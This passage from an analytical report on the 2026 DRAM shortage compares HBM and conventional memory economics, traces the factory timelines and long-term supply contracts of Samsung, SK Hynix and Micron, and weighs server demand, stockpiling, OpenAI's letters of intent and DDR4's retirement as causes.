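| Hart | HBM4 before the increase, $600 for 36 GB | $2.08 |
| Hart | HBM4 in 2027, possibly $1,300 for 36 GB | $4.51 |
| Cantor, via 박 | SK Hynix's HBM4 for Nvidia | $4.00 |
| Cantor, via 박 | SK Hynix's HBM4 for Broadcom | $4.50 |
| Cantor, via 박 | SK Hynix's HBM4 for AMD | $5.00 |
| 快科技 | Samsung's asking price for HBM4 in 2027 | middle to upper $4 range |
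| TrendForce, via EconoTimes | HBM4 in 2027 | $3.00–$5.50 |

All of these figures are second-hand, and Samsung's was an opening offer, but they agree well enough to suggest a typical price between $4 and $5. At Hart's prices, the price of the eight stacks on a Rubin chip would rise from $4,800 to $10,400.

快科技 describes Samsung's offer as more than three times the price of HBM3E. That is correct only if the offer was above $4.50, and much of the increase comes from the change of generation. TrendForce's forecast that the average HBM price will rise by 121% in 2027 also reflects customers moving from HBM3E to the more expensive HBM4, so the price of any one product may rise by less. Hart treats the 121% as the increase for HBM4 itself, which looks like a misreading, although the prices per stack in the same article imply a rise of about 117%.

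For these prices to put HBM back in front, they would have to exceed about $6.70 to $8 per gigabit in 2027, the range at which HBM would match conventional DRAM's revenue per wafer. This assumes a trade ratio of three and an average DRAM price of about $2.25 to $2.65 per gigabit that year. The DRAM estimate applies TrendForce's forecasts to Counterpoint's average of $1.90 for the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects conventional prices to rise by another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, and then more slowly through 2027.

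None of the reported prices is that high. At $4.50, an HBM wafer would bring in roughly 57% to 67% as much as a conventional one. That is a large improvement on the third quarter of 2026, when HBM4 at $2.08 would have brought in about 36%. The most expensive contracts could still put HBM ahead if the trade ratio were only two, which is too low for HBM4. At a ratio of four, even $5.50 would leave it well behind. (The $1.90 is an average for all DRAM, including a little HBM, so the sum is approximate.)

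HBM comes closer when measured by margin. If its margin was 60% in 2026, a 121% price increase with no change in cost would raise it to about 82%, compared with Micron's company-wide margin of 87% in the summer. HBM4 costs more to make than HBM3E, so the actual margin should be lower.

On 30 September, Micron told investors that it had signed agreements for most of its 2027 HBM supply at much higher prices, which would narrow the gap between the gross margins of HBM and conventional DRAM. On 28 October, SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said that the company had settled 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers and that the difference in profitability would shrink meaningfully. Neither company predicted that HBM would catch up.

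Samsung announced a day later that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices, which it didn't disclose, and that customers were still asking for more. SK Hynix's customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply, according to 董 in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Such requests can exaggerate real demand, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. But the makers did get large price increases, which are harder to explain without a real shortage of HBM.

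In 2027, HBM will probably have nearly as high a profit margin as conventional DRAM but clearly earn less profit per wafer. TechInsights expects HBM's price advantage to widen again through the rest of the decade. It will have to widen considerably for HBM to match conventional DRAM per wafer, because the trade ratio is rising too. Samsung expects HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, to have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, which will increase the amount of conventional DRAM that each gigabit of HBM displaces, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. If the ratio reached four while conventional DRAM stayed near $2.50 per gigabit, HBM would have to sell for $10 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer, about twice the price buyers have reportedly accepted for 2027.

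## Why DRAM production could not be expanded in time

Very high prices led to little extra DRAM. Over the two quarters to early September 2026, Micron's average DRAM price rose by about 90% in total, while the number of bits it shipped rose by less than a tenth, according to Micron's June results and Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Micron's forecast for the industry's shipment growth in 2026 rose only from around 20% in December 2025 to the mid-20s by the end of September, as 鲍 reports. A year of record prices therefore added only about 4% to the memory supply Micron had originally forecast.

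A DRAM maker can produce more bits by moving to a denser process, fitting more machines into its existing cleanrooms, converting flash memory space to DRAM, or building a new factory. Makers were doing all four in 2026, but the quick methods added little output and larger expansions take years.

### More bits from existing factories

A denser process takes a long time to spread through a factory. Micron's 1-gamma process had reached mature yields by September 2025, according to the company's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), but Micron expected it to supply most of its DRAM bits only from the second half of 2026. The next process will enter volume production only in the second half of 2027, so it can add little to supply before 2028.

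Each new process also adds fewer bits than earlier ones did. SK Hynix told investors in October that it was getting harder to raise output through finer processes, while production needed more resources, according to 董. A finer process generally has more steps, so the same number of wafers needs more machines and floor space. If a new process put 20% more bits on each wafer but each wafer took up 10% more cleanroom space, a full factory would produce only 9% more bits.

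Micron is extending its factory in Hiroshima partly to make room for newer processes. It has also signed a multi-year agreement with ASML, the Dutch company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. In June, Micron predicted that its average cost per bit of DRAM would rise from then on, because its products were becoming more complex and new factories are expensive to start up. Such a rise is unusual in an industry where denser processes have long pushed costs down.

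Adding machines to an existing cleanroom is faster than building a new one, but it requires free space. In December 2025, Micron was bringing forward equipment orders and speeding up installation, and by June 2026 it was also replacing and upgrading older machines. SK Hynix had more room in its new M15X plant. It expected to ship about 25% more DRAM bits in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, as M15X approached full output and more lines moved to the 1c process. Some of that increase is HBM4, so not all of it will go to buyers of conventional memory. Once M15X is full, SK Hynix will have no room for additional machines until its next cleanroom opens.

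Flash memory factories already have cleanrooms, but makers have to install DRAM machines in them. Micron said in June that the industry was moving some of this space to DRAM, slowing the growth of flash supply. But flash was scarce too. Micron's flash prices rose by around 30% in the quarter to early September, faster than its DRAM prices. The company is building a new flash factory in Singapore, due to start production in the second half of 2028.

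Converting flash production to DRAM may become more attractive in 2027. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to start falling early that year while DRAM remains in short supply (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

### New factories and their dates

In July, Samsung's memory chief, Jaejune Kim, said that a new factory takes more than three years to start production and that significant new supply was unlikely before 2028, as 董 reported. Micron blames the slow expansion on long construction times, a shortage of skilled building workers, permits and the need for more electricity. After opening, a new factory usually takes several more quarters to add much supply.

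Even buying a finished building saves only limited time. Micron had recently acquired a site at Tongluo, Taiwan, with an existing 300,000-square-foot fab. In June it expected meaningful shipments from there in mid-2027, about a quarter earlier than first planned. It has also begun building a second cleanroom of similar size there.

The Micron dates below come from its September results. SK Hynix's plans come from its October call, as reported by 董 and by 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

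| Factory | Maker | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | full output by the end of 2026 |
| Yongin, first factory | SK Hynix | output to build up in 2027 |
| Tongluo, existing building | Micron | meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first factory | Micron | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| Hiroshima extension | Micron | first output in late 2028 |
| Idaho, second factory | Micron | first wafers in late 2028 |
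| P5, Pyeongtaek | Samsung | 2028, as planned in November 2025 |
| New York, first factory | Micron | first wafers in 2030 |

In December 2025, Micron moved up the date for its first Idaho factory from the second half of 2027, and it has kept to the new date since. Its New York factory, where it broke ground in January 2026, shows how long a project can take from the start. SK Hynix is planning another plant in Cheongju, M17. Samsung's P4 is further along than P5, which is on the same site, and Samsung has been fitting P4 out in stages.

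These factories will not speed up supply growth in the next two years. Micron expects industry DRAM shipments to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, slightly less than in 2026. The new wafers will mostly make up for the smaller gains from each new process and for the growing share of wafers that goes to HBM.

Samsung expects the shortage to last through 2028 and SK Hynix through 2030, while Micron can't predict when supply will catch up with demand. All three sell memory and benefit if customers believe them, but TechInsights, a research firm, also expects no resolution before late in the decade (*The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close*, 2026).

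### Why the factories were not already there

If a factory takes more than three years to build, a maker that wanted one running by early 2026 had to start it by the end of 2022. Memory prices were falling steeply then. Makers had expanded for the pandemic boom in PCs and phones, and their customers had then stopped buying and used up the chips they had in stock.

Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023 and SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion, while Micron lost $5.8 billion in its fiscal year. Micron cut its capital spending by about 40% that year and SK Hynix by more than half. Samsung kept spending, but it suspended work on its P5 plant in early 2024 and resumed only in November 2025, after the shortage had begun.

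In a typical DRAM boom, several makers build factories at once, the factories open at about the same time, and prices collapse. Because a factory costs far more to build than to keep running, makers tend to keep producing after prices have fallen. Recovery can take years. Micron's quarterly free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, set a record in 2018 that stood until the autumn of 2025.

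When spending recovered, HBM was a priority. In December 2025, Micron raised its budget for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion and said the increase would go mainly to HBM and 1-gamma production. Neither use adds many wafers, since both mostly change what a factory does with the wafers it already handles.

### Capital spending during the shortage

Micron has since raised its spending plans at every revision. It spent $13.8 billion in fiscal 2025. In March 2026 it forecast more than $25 billion for fiscal 2026 and at least $10 billion more than that for 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). Analysts had expected $22.4 billion for 2026. By the end of September, Micron planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, so the year's total should exceed $50 billion.

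Most of Micron's spending increase for fiscal 2027 is for building factories rather than equipping them, and the company expects the extra cleanroom space to open from late 2028. Construction spending produces no memory in the year it is made, so total spending can double while output grows at the same pace as before.

Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won (about $58 billion) in its chip division in 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. As of October 2025, Samsung had planned to invest about 41 trillion won that year. The 2026 total is not all memory spending, because the division also makes processors for other companies and is equipping a factory in Texas to make them.

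SK Hynix has promised to invest much more in 2027, in machines for newer processes, the first Yongin factory and faster construction in Korea and abroad. But it warned investors that more investment and more factories do not automatically mean more supply.

### The long-term agreements

In 2026 all three makers signed long-term agreements that commit customers to buy set volumes for several years. Previously, customers could cut orders when prices fell, so the makers carried most of the risk of building a new factory.

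| Maker | Agreements by autumn 2026 | Output covered | Customers' guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 10 large customers, with 10 more in talks | target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | large prepayments |
| SK Hynix | 14 customers | over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | deposits |
| Micron | 26 agreements | over 35% of revenue through 2030 | $32 billion, mostly cash deposits |

Micron has explained its terms in the most detail. Most of its agreements run for five years, from 2026 to the end of 2030, while those with carmakers usually last three. They are take-or-pay contracts, so customers pay for the agreed volume even if they no longer want the memory. In the largest ones signed by June, the price of existing products can't rise above the market price of the second quarter of 2026 or fall below an agreed floor. Micron said that even at the floor, its gross margin would be much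 higher than at the peak of any earlier boom.

The ceiling probably helped those customers immediately, since Micron's average DRAM price rose by another high-teens percentage in the next quarter. Later customers got worse terms. Micron bases any new pricing on current market conditions, and about a quarter of the expected revenue from its agreements has no set price range.

The floor prices are secret, but Micron's totals allow a rough estimate. If its quarterly revenue stayed at the $61.5 billion it forecast for the autumn, 35% of revenue through 2030 would be about $365 billion. About three-quarters of that, or $275 billion, would have a defined price range. Micron puts the guaranteed minimum at about $150 billion, a little over half of that $275 billion. If the two figures cover comparable volumes, prices could fall by nearly half before the floors took effect. With costs unchanged, Micron's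 gross margin would then drop from 87% to about 76%, which fits its description of the floors.

The deposits help pay for new factories, but Micron hardly needs the cash. Its operations brought in $44 billion in the quarter to early September, and it has to return the deposits in the later years of the contracts. The customers' commitment to buy matters more. They must pay for part of the output whatever happens to demand, which makes expansion an easier decision for a company that went through the 2023 downturn. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, attributed the higher spending to the clearer view of demand that the agreements provided and to the long lead time of a new site.

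SK Hynix's agreements also normally last five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range. Counting volumes still under negotiation, the company considers its DRAM and HBM effectively sold out through 2029. Some customers want to extend their contracts beyond five years. Samsung at first negotiated mainly with the largest technology companies, but by October its talks had widened to include makers of phones, cars and network equipment. It says existing customers are asking for more than it can spare.

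These contracts make the shortage worse for buyers who don't have them. If supply is 4% below demand, and buyers with guaranteed full delivery account for 60% of demand, the remaining buyers get 10% less than they want. By the end of September 2026, Micron's customers had committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its negotiations were for 2028 supply. A small company that tries to buy memory from Micron in 2027 will have to bid for what is left.

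The contracts could leave customers with too much memory. Most expire at the end of 2030 or in 2031, and by then the second Idaho factory, P5 and the first New York factory should all be producing. If AI companies need less memory than they expected, they will still have to pay for the contracted volumes and may resell what they can't use.

### How much CXMT can add

China's CXMT sells little or no HBM, so almost all of its extra output goes to the conventional market. But it earns only 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue, which makes it too small to end the shortage quickly. If its share of the bits produced is similar, a 30% increase in its output would raise world supply by less than 3%.

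Export controls also hold CXMT back. American rules restrict sales to China of equipment for making advanced DRAM, and ASML can't sell EUV machines there. CXMT can make DDR5 with older lithography, but it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes more machine time per wafer.

CXMT also has little reason to undercut other DRAM makers while memory is scarce, since it can sell what it makes at the going price. That could change when supply catches up, as it seems to be doing in flash. YMTC, a Chinese flash maker, had 14% of world flash shipments in the second quarter of 2026 and was expanding. After Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for flash drives, TrendForce noticed that YMTC became more flexible on price. Some of those cloud companies also cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term contracts didn't cover, but North American buyers bought that memory.

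### Whether the makers are holding supply back

Gross margins above 80% invite suspicion that the makers are keeping memory scarce on purpose. In October, Han (2026) wrote in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments". Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two or three quarters.

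DRAM makers say their cleanrooms are full. Micron said in December 2025 that it was "disappointed to be unable to meet demand" in every part of its market, and has since repeated that only new cleanroom space and newer processes can close the gap between supply and demand.

The memory makers' shipments support them on this point. All the forecasts for 2026 show output rising, and a day after Han's article SK Hynix predicted its 25% increase for the fourth quarter. That makes a 30% to 50% fall in total supply implausible. Han's sources may have meant the memory left over for buyers without long-term agreements, which could well shrink that much as the contracts take effect. Micron also did not appear to be hoarding chips when the shortage began, because its inventory fell by $150 million in the autumn of 2025. Later figures from all three makers would be a better test.

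The charge that memory makers are restricting supply is stronger for factories than for finished chips. SK Hynix openly plans to limit the risk of a glut by putting up the shells of its Yongin and M17 buildings early, but opening the cleanrooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires. Micron promises investors that it will stay "disciplined". Neither company is short of money. SK Hynix intends to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), more than Samsung is investing in its whole chip business that year. Micron plans to return all its excess cash over time.

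More money would not have produced much more memory in 2026 because factories take so long to build. It could increase output from 2028 onwards, so a customer might fairly ask why SK Hynix is buying back shares instead of opening its cleanrooms all at once.

Each of the three makers can have reason to be this cautious without colluding with the others. Suppose a maker with a quarter of the market raises its output by 10%. World supply grows by 2.5%, and if that lowers prices by 10%, the maker's revenue falls by 1% even though it has paid for the extra capacity. Prices could easily be that sensitive, since a shortfall of a few per cent helped to double them. If each maker builds slowly for this reason, buyers will pay much the same as if the three had agreed to do so. Long-term agreements with price floors weaken this motive, because they limit the maker's losses from falling prices on the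 volumes they cover.

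## Causes of the shortage other than HBM

HBM's larger share of wafers made conventional DRAM output in 2026 about 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. That was enough to matter in a tight market, but it doesn't explain why the market was so tight. Cloud companies bought far more ordinary server memory than analysts had forecast, buyers of every size ordered early, and memory makers were phasing out DDR4 while many customers still needed it. Server demand probably contributed about as much to the 2026 shortage as that year's shift of wafers to HBM. The effect of early buying is harder to measure, but it could have been just as large.

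### More servers than anyone forecast

In October 2025, TrendForce's *DDR5 Supply Shortfall Drives Prices Higher; 2026 Profits Will Surpass HBM3e* (2025) forecast that demand for server DRAM would grow by more than 20% in 2026. A week later, TrendForce put growth in the number of servers at about 4%. Most of the extra demand would therefore have to come from putting about 15% more memory in each server (1.20 ÷ 1.04).

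Forecasts for the number of servers then rose steeply. The November figure below comes from TrendForce's *4Q25 Server Market Report*.

| Published | Forecaster | Growth in server shipments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TrendForce | about 4% |
| November 2025 | TrendForce | 9.3% |
| January 2026 | TrendForce | 12.8% |
| May 2026 | DIGITIMES | 19.2% |
| July 2026 | TrendForce | 17% |

AI servers account for only a small part of the upward revision to TrendForce's 2026 server shipment forecast. TrendForce raised its forecast for AI server growth from over 20% to about 28%, and it expected AI servers to make up 17% of all servers shipped in 2026, according to I-Connect007. These figures imply that expected growth in ordinary servers, which have no accelerators and use DDR5 rather than HBM, rose from about 1% to about 15%.

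If memory per server still grew by 15%, server DRAM demand would have grown by about 35% in 2026 (1.17 × 1.15). This estimate is rough because some buyers may have installed less memory when prices were high.

Some of this demand came from AI. In January, TrendForce expected Google and Microsoft to buy more general-purpose servers to handle inference, the work of running trained models for users. Hsiao, in *Agentic AI drives general server demand*, attributes the strong first quarter partly to AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which led cloud companies to shift purchases towards general-purpose servers. But Hsiao also found traditional companies replacing old machines, and Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, expected ageing servers to need replacing over several years. Nobody has published how much of the growth in server memory came from AI and how much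 from replacing old servers, so it would be wrong to count all of it as AI demand.

Demand for DRAM might have been even higher if other server parts had not been in short supply. In April, TrendForce reported that the wait for the small chip that lets operators manage a server remotely had grown from 11–16 weeks to 21–26 weeks because chip suppliers were prioritizing AI orders.

### More processors for each accelerator

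AI servers also need more conventional DRAM than they used to. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, repeatedly calling the model to choose an action, running a program or a search, and returning the result to the model. Accelerators run the model, but CPUs do most of the other work. The running record of the conversation also gets longer with each step. Recomputing it takes a lot of computation, so operators store it in both HBM and conventional DRAM.

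TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, published in May 2026, describes a move from one CPU for every eight accelerators towards one for every four or fewer. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two accelerators. The table shows the effect on memory for a fixed number of accelerators. It assumes 512 GB per CPU, Chiam and colleagues' figure for Grace, the CPU in Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

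| CPUs per accelerator | CPUs for 72 accelerators | Conventional DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 9 | 4.6 TB |
| 1 to 4 | 18 | 9.2 TB |
| 1 to 2 | 36 | 18.4 TB |

Grace's successor, Vera, can have 1,536 GB of memory, which would raise the rack's conventional DRAM to about 55 terabytes. Even if Nvidia halves Vera's memory, as TrendForce reported in August, the rack would have about six times as much conventional DRAM as 72 accelerators with one CPU for every eight accelerators.

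Vera's memory comes on SOCAMMs, small removable modules of LPDDR5X, the same memory that premium phones use. Server designers like LPDDR5X because it uses less electricity than DDR5 to move data, and the modules are easier to replace than chips soldered to the board. Samsung and SK Hynix both make the current version, SOCAMM2, as 권 reported in November.

A million Vera CPUs, enough for two million Rubin accelerators, would use about 1.5 exabytes of LPDDR5X at 1,536 GB each. That is 3% of the world's DRAM in 2026, or the memory of 128 million phones with 12 GB each. With half the memory per CPU, the share would be 1.5%.

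### Empty warehouses and open-ended orders

DRAM suppliers had 13 to 17 weeks' worth of unsold memory in late 2024. They had three to eight weeks' worth by July 2025 and two to four by October, according to TrendForce figures in Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*.

While suppliers had DRAM in stock, they could fill extra orders from it, so demand could exceed production for months without a large rise in prices. Once the stock ran out, buyers had to outbid each other for new production, which may be why prices rose so suddenly.

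A fall from 15 weeks of stock to three would have added almost a quarter of a year's production to the market. The true addition was probably smaller, because Micron expected the industry to ship another 20% more in 2026, with the stock gone. It would hardly have expected that if 2025's shipments had depended so heavily on stock.

Customers put some of this memory into new servers, phones and PCs and kept some as inventory. TrendForce noted in October 2025 that buyers had brought orders forward earlier in the year because of tariffs, while sales of finished products were still weak. Asus told Reuters in November that it had about four months of inventory, including memory. The large cloud companies matter most, but there are no comparable public figures for them.

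In October 2025, cloud companies sought more memory than they needed that quarter. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron to accept open-ended orders, offering to buy whatever it could deliver at any price, according to two people briefed on the talks. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix in October and November to ask for larger allocations, though SK Hynix had already sold its entire 2026 output.

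In February 2026, TrendForce observed that cloud companies were putting supply ahead of price, so everyone else had to accept higher prices to keep their allocations, according to I-Connect007.

Open-ended orders make it hard to tell how much memory buyers need. A company that needs 100 modules and expects each of the three makers to deliver only a third of its order may order 100 from each, so that together they receive orders for 300. Reuters did not establish that this happened, but the conditions for it existed. Makers' statements about how far orders exceed supply are therefore weak evidence of the size of the shortage.

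Extra stock would have had a real effect on the market, however. If every buyer decided to hold two more weeks of memory, that year's demand would rise by about 4% (2 ÷ 52), as much as the whole shortfall that GF Securities estimated in early 2026. One extra week would account for all of TrendForce's estimate of 1% to 2%. The increase would happen only once, and demand would fall by the same amount if buyers later ran their stocks down.

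Traders and shoppers hoarded too, but on a much smaller scale. Reuters found a dealer in Beijing holding 20,000 units of DDR4 and a shop in Tokyo that limited customers to eight memory and storage products each. Even if each of the dealer's units was a 32 GB module, they would amount to about 0.001% of the world's annual DRAM output. Hoarding on this scale can move prices on the spot market, where little memory is traded, but it can't have caused a global shortage.

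### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

A popular explanation is that a single buyer, OpenAI, caused the shortage. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data-centre programme. Reports soon followed that OpenAI would take up to 40% of the world's DRAM. TrendForce repeated that figure from Tom's Hardware in *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*.

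OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix did not commit it to buy 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. OpenAI (2025) described 900,000 wafer starts a month as a target for the two companies' production and left the details for later. SK Group (2025) called its agreement a letter of intent, which records the parties' plans but normally doesn't bind them. SK Hynix would prepare to meet demand of "up to" 900,000 wafers a month, with actual volumes still to be discussed. Reuters gives 2029 as the date for reaching that level. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) still described the figure as a production target, not a binding order.

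Accounts of the deals also differ in other ways. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that a South Korean presidential adviser said OpenAI wanted 900,000 wafers "in 2029", which could mean the whole year, but both companies' statements give a monthly figure. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* describes the purchase as raw, unfinished wafers, whereas SK Group's statement refers to HBM.

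The 40% figure is reasonable as a share of present capacity. If the three big makers process 1.8 to 2.3 million DRAM wafers a month in 2026, as their HBM capacity implies, 900,000 wafers a month would be 39% to 50% of the total. It would be a smaller share of their capacity in 2029. It would also be about twice the number of wafers the whole industry can use for HBM at the end of 2026, so the makers could not have supplied that many in 2025 or 2026.

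The letters could therefore have affected prices in 2025 only by changing what other buyers expected. This is plausible because the American cloud companies placed their open-ended orders with Micron in the same month. But suppliers' stocks had already fallen to three to eight weeks of supply by July, so the market was tightening well before OpenAI's announcement.

Kotaku points out that no DRAM had changed hands under the letters, and argues that the announcement had a huge effect on memory makers' share prices. It cites a 238% rise in SK Hynix's shares between 5 September 2025 and 5 March 2026. But that period begins almost four weeks before the announcement and includes the doubling of DRAM prices, which would have lifted the shares anyway. Share prices in the days around 1 October would be better evidence, and buyers' accounts of why they ordered more would be better still.

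OpenAI's later behaviour also suggests that the letters secured little memory. At the end of October 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met both companies in South Korea but left without announcing a supply deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. Just before the trip, Altman had complained of a "very supply-constrained environment", which he would have had less reason to do if OpenAI had a firm claim on 40% of the world's DRAM.

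### The end of DDR4

DDR4 became scarce partly because memory makers had decided to stop producing it. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would end production of one type of DDR4 during 2025, according to a letter seen by Reuters. In June 2025, Micron gave notice that it would stop shipping DDR4 and LPDDR4, the version used in phones, within six to nine months. A source told Reuters that China's CXMT had also ended most of its DDR4 production.

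Reuters attributes Samsung's and SK Hynix's move to more profitable products, including HBM and DDR5, partly to competition from CXMT, which sold cheaper memory. The timing was poor because owners of older data centres and PCs were starting to replace them, phones were selling better than expected, and much of this equipment still used conventional chips. Samsung later extended DDR4 production.

By November 2026, DDR4 cost 42% more per gigabit than the newer DDR5 on the spot market. 권 gives average spot prices of $42.71 for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip and $60.33 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, or $5.34 and $3.77 per gigabit. The shift of wafers to HBM alone does not obviously explain why DDR4 was so much more expensive. However, the spot market is small, and the gap between contract prices may differ.

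Customers can't easily switch from DDR4 to DDR5, because a computer designed for DDR4 won't accept the newer memory. Some turned to used chips. Caramon, a California company that resells memory from scrapped servers, told Reuters that its monthly sales had risen from about $500,000 to between $800,000 and $900,000. Others went to Winbond, a Taiwanese maker with about 1% of the DRAM market, where one customer asked for a six-year contract.

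Retiring DDR4 probably did little to reduce the total supply of DRAM. A wafer of DDR5 made on a newer process holds more bits than a wafer of DDR4, so converting an old line eventually increases total output, though the line produces nothing during the conversion. The retirement explains much of the trouble for makers of older PCs, televisions and industrial equipment, but it doesn't explain why DDR5 server modules doubled in price. It increased DDR5 demand only to the extent that it led customers to replace or redesign their products sooner.

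### HBM and server demand compared

Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand. These figures imply total demand of about 50 exabytes and HBM demand of about 4.4 exabytes, or 9% of the total. TrendForce estimates the same share for the end of the year.

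Micron expected data centres to use more than half of all DRAM in 2026. Half of 50 exabytes, minus the HBM, leaves a little over 20 exabytes of conventional DRAM for servers. The table uses that figure, so all its entries are approximate.

| Change in 2026 | Exabytes |
|---|---|
| Growth in server DRAM demand, at 20% | 3.4 |
| Growth in server DRAM demand, at 35% | 5.3 |
| Conventional DRAM lost to HBM's gain in wafer share during 2026 | 2.3 |
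| Conventional DRAM lost to HBM's growth since 2024 | 4.5–6.5 |
| Two extra weeks of stock for every buyer | 1.9 |
| DRAM freed by a 10–15% fall in consumer shipments | 1.4–2.1 |

Server demand grew by more than HBM displaced in 2026. But conventional DRAM supply also grew by about 20%, so server demand could have grown at the same rate without taking memory from other buyers. Only growth above that rate contributed to the shortage. If server demand grew by 35%, the excess was about 2.2 exabytes, almost exactly the amount HBM displaced that year. If it grew by only 20%, there was no excess and HBM was the larger cause.

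HBM looks more important when measured from 2024, although a fair comparison would also include the growth in server demand during 2025. On either measure, HBM and server memory together explain more of the shortage than HBM alone, and AI companies and their cloud suppliers account for much of the demand for both. "AI demand" therefore sums up the cause better than "HBM", although some of the server demand came from companies replacing old servers.

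Chiam and colleagues give HBM a bigger role, writing that it is taking most of the industry's new wafer capacity. This is consistent with a rise of only four percentage points in its share of wafers, because a modest change in share can use up nearly all the growth in capacity. If HBM goes from 18% to 22% of wafers while the total grows by 7%, HBM takes about 5.5 of every 7 new wafers. If the total grows by less than 5%, the number of wafers for conventional DRAM falls, and its output can grow only because each wafer holds more bits. HBM's use of new capacity is the best argument for treating it as a main cause, because the new wafers could otherwise have been used to make memory for the servers that nobody had forecast.

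### What the timing suggests

Conventional DRAM became scarce before HBM did. According to TrendForce, HBM buyers still had ample stocks in October 2025, but cloud companies expanding their data centres were already pushing up conventional DRAM contract prices with larger orders. These prices doubled in the first quarter of 2026, before most of that year's shift to HBM.

That is evidence against HBM as the immediate trigger, but it doesn't rule out HBM as a contributing cause. The makers had been moving wafers to HBM since 2023, and the conventional DRAM they didn't make in 2024 and 2025 would have kept stocks higher for longer. Most likely, HBM's earlier growth left the makers with little spare output, orders from cloud companies used up stocks during 2025, and buyers who feared running out then placed even more orders early.

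When memory prices began rising sharply, TrendForce still expected server shipments to grow only 4%, which doesn't fit this sequence perfectly. Either cloud companies were already ordering memory for servers that analysts had not yet counted, or they were buying more than those servers needed. The servers did ship later, which supports the first explanation, but both could be true.

Another cause was underinvestment. DRAM makers had cut spending after the 2022–23 slump, so they couldn't produce much more when orders rose, and the extra demand raised prices. In hindsight they built too little, but at the end of 2024 they had three or four months of unsold DRAM and little reason to think they needed more factories. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights told Reuters that one could say the industry "was caught off-guard".

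Better data could settle much of this. Quarterly figures for wafers started on each product since 2023 would show when HBM displaced conventional DRAM and by how much. Figures for server DRAM shipments, split between AI and ordinary servers, would show how much of the non-HBM demand came from AI. Comparing the memory each cloud company bought with the memory in the servers it installed would show how much it stockpiled. Memory makers and cloud companies have most of these figures but don't publish them.

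### When Chinese buyers cut their orders

The last quarter of 2026 provided a partial test of how much demand was real. Early in the quarter, some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM not covered by long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly took the memory instead, according to a TrendForce release of 25 November carried in TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. TrendForce still expects total DRAM demand to grow strongly in 2027.

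If inflated orders had caused most of the shortage, the Chinese cuts should have left the makers with surplus memory. Something similar happened in flash storage, where Chinese companies cut more than North American ones added, and TrendForce now expects prices to fall. 권 attributes the flash cuts to difficulty obtaining GPUs, high stocks and slow income from AI. The high stocks suggest that some Chinese companies had bought too much flash, and they may have bought too much DRAM as well.

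The North American purchases show that other buyers were waiting, but not why they wanted the memory. A company that buys DRAM for a data centre due to open in 2028 may only be moving the stockpile from one country to another. Two days after the release, Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reported TrendForce's finding that DRAM buying had slowed slightly since early in the quarter. Companies were reviewing their 2027 and 2028 plans because of possible changes in American policy and in Nvidia's financing for smaller cloud companies.

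Prices in 2027 should provide a clearer test of HBM's role. In June, TrendForce forecast that HBM's share of wafers would rise by eight percentage points that year, twice the rise in 2026. If HBM's share were the main influence on conventional DRAM prices, they should rise faster in 2027 than in 2026. Yet in TrendForce's main forecast, price increases shrink each quarter and possibly stop in the second half of the year. Such a slowdown could have other causes, since high prices will already have driven some buyers away and HBM may not get all the wafers in the forecast. But if prices level off while HBM takes many more wafers, that will be strong evidence that server orders and stockpiling contributed more than HBM to the price jump in early 2026.

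## How the shortfall raised prices and who went without memory

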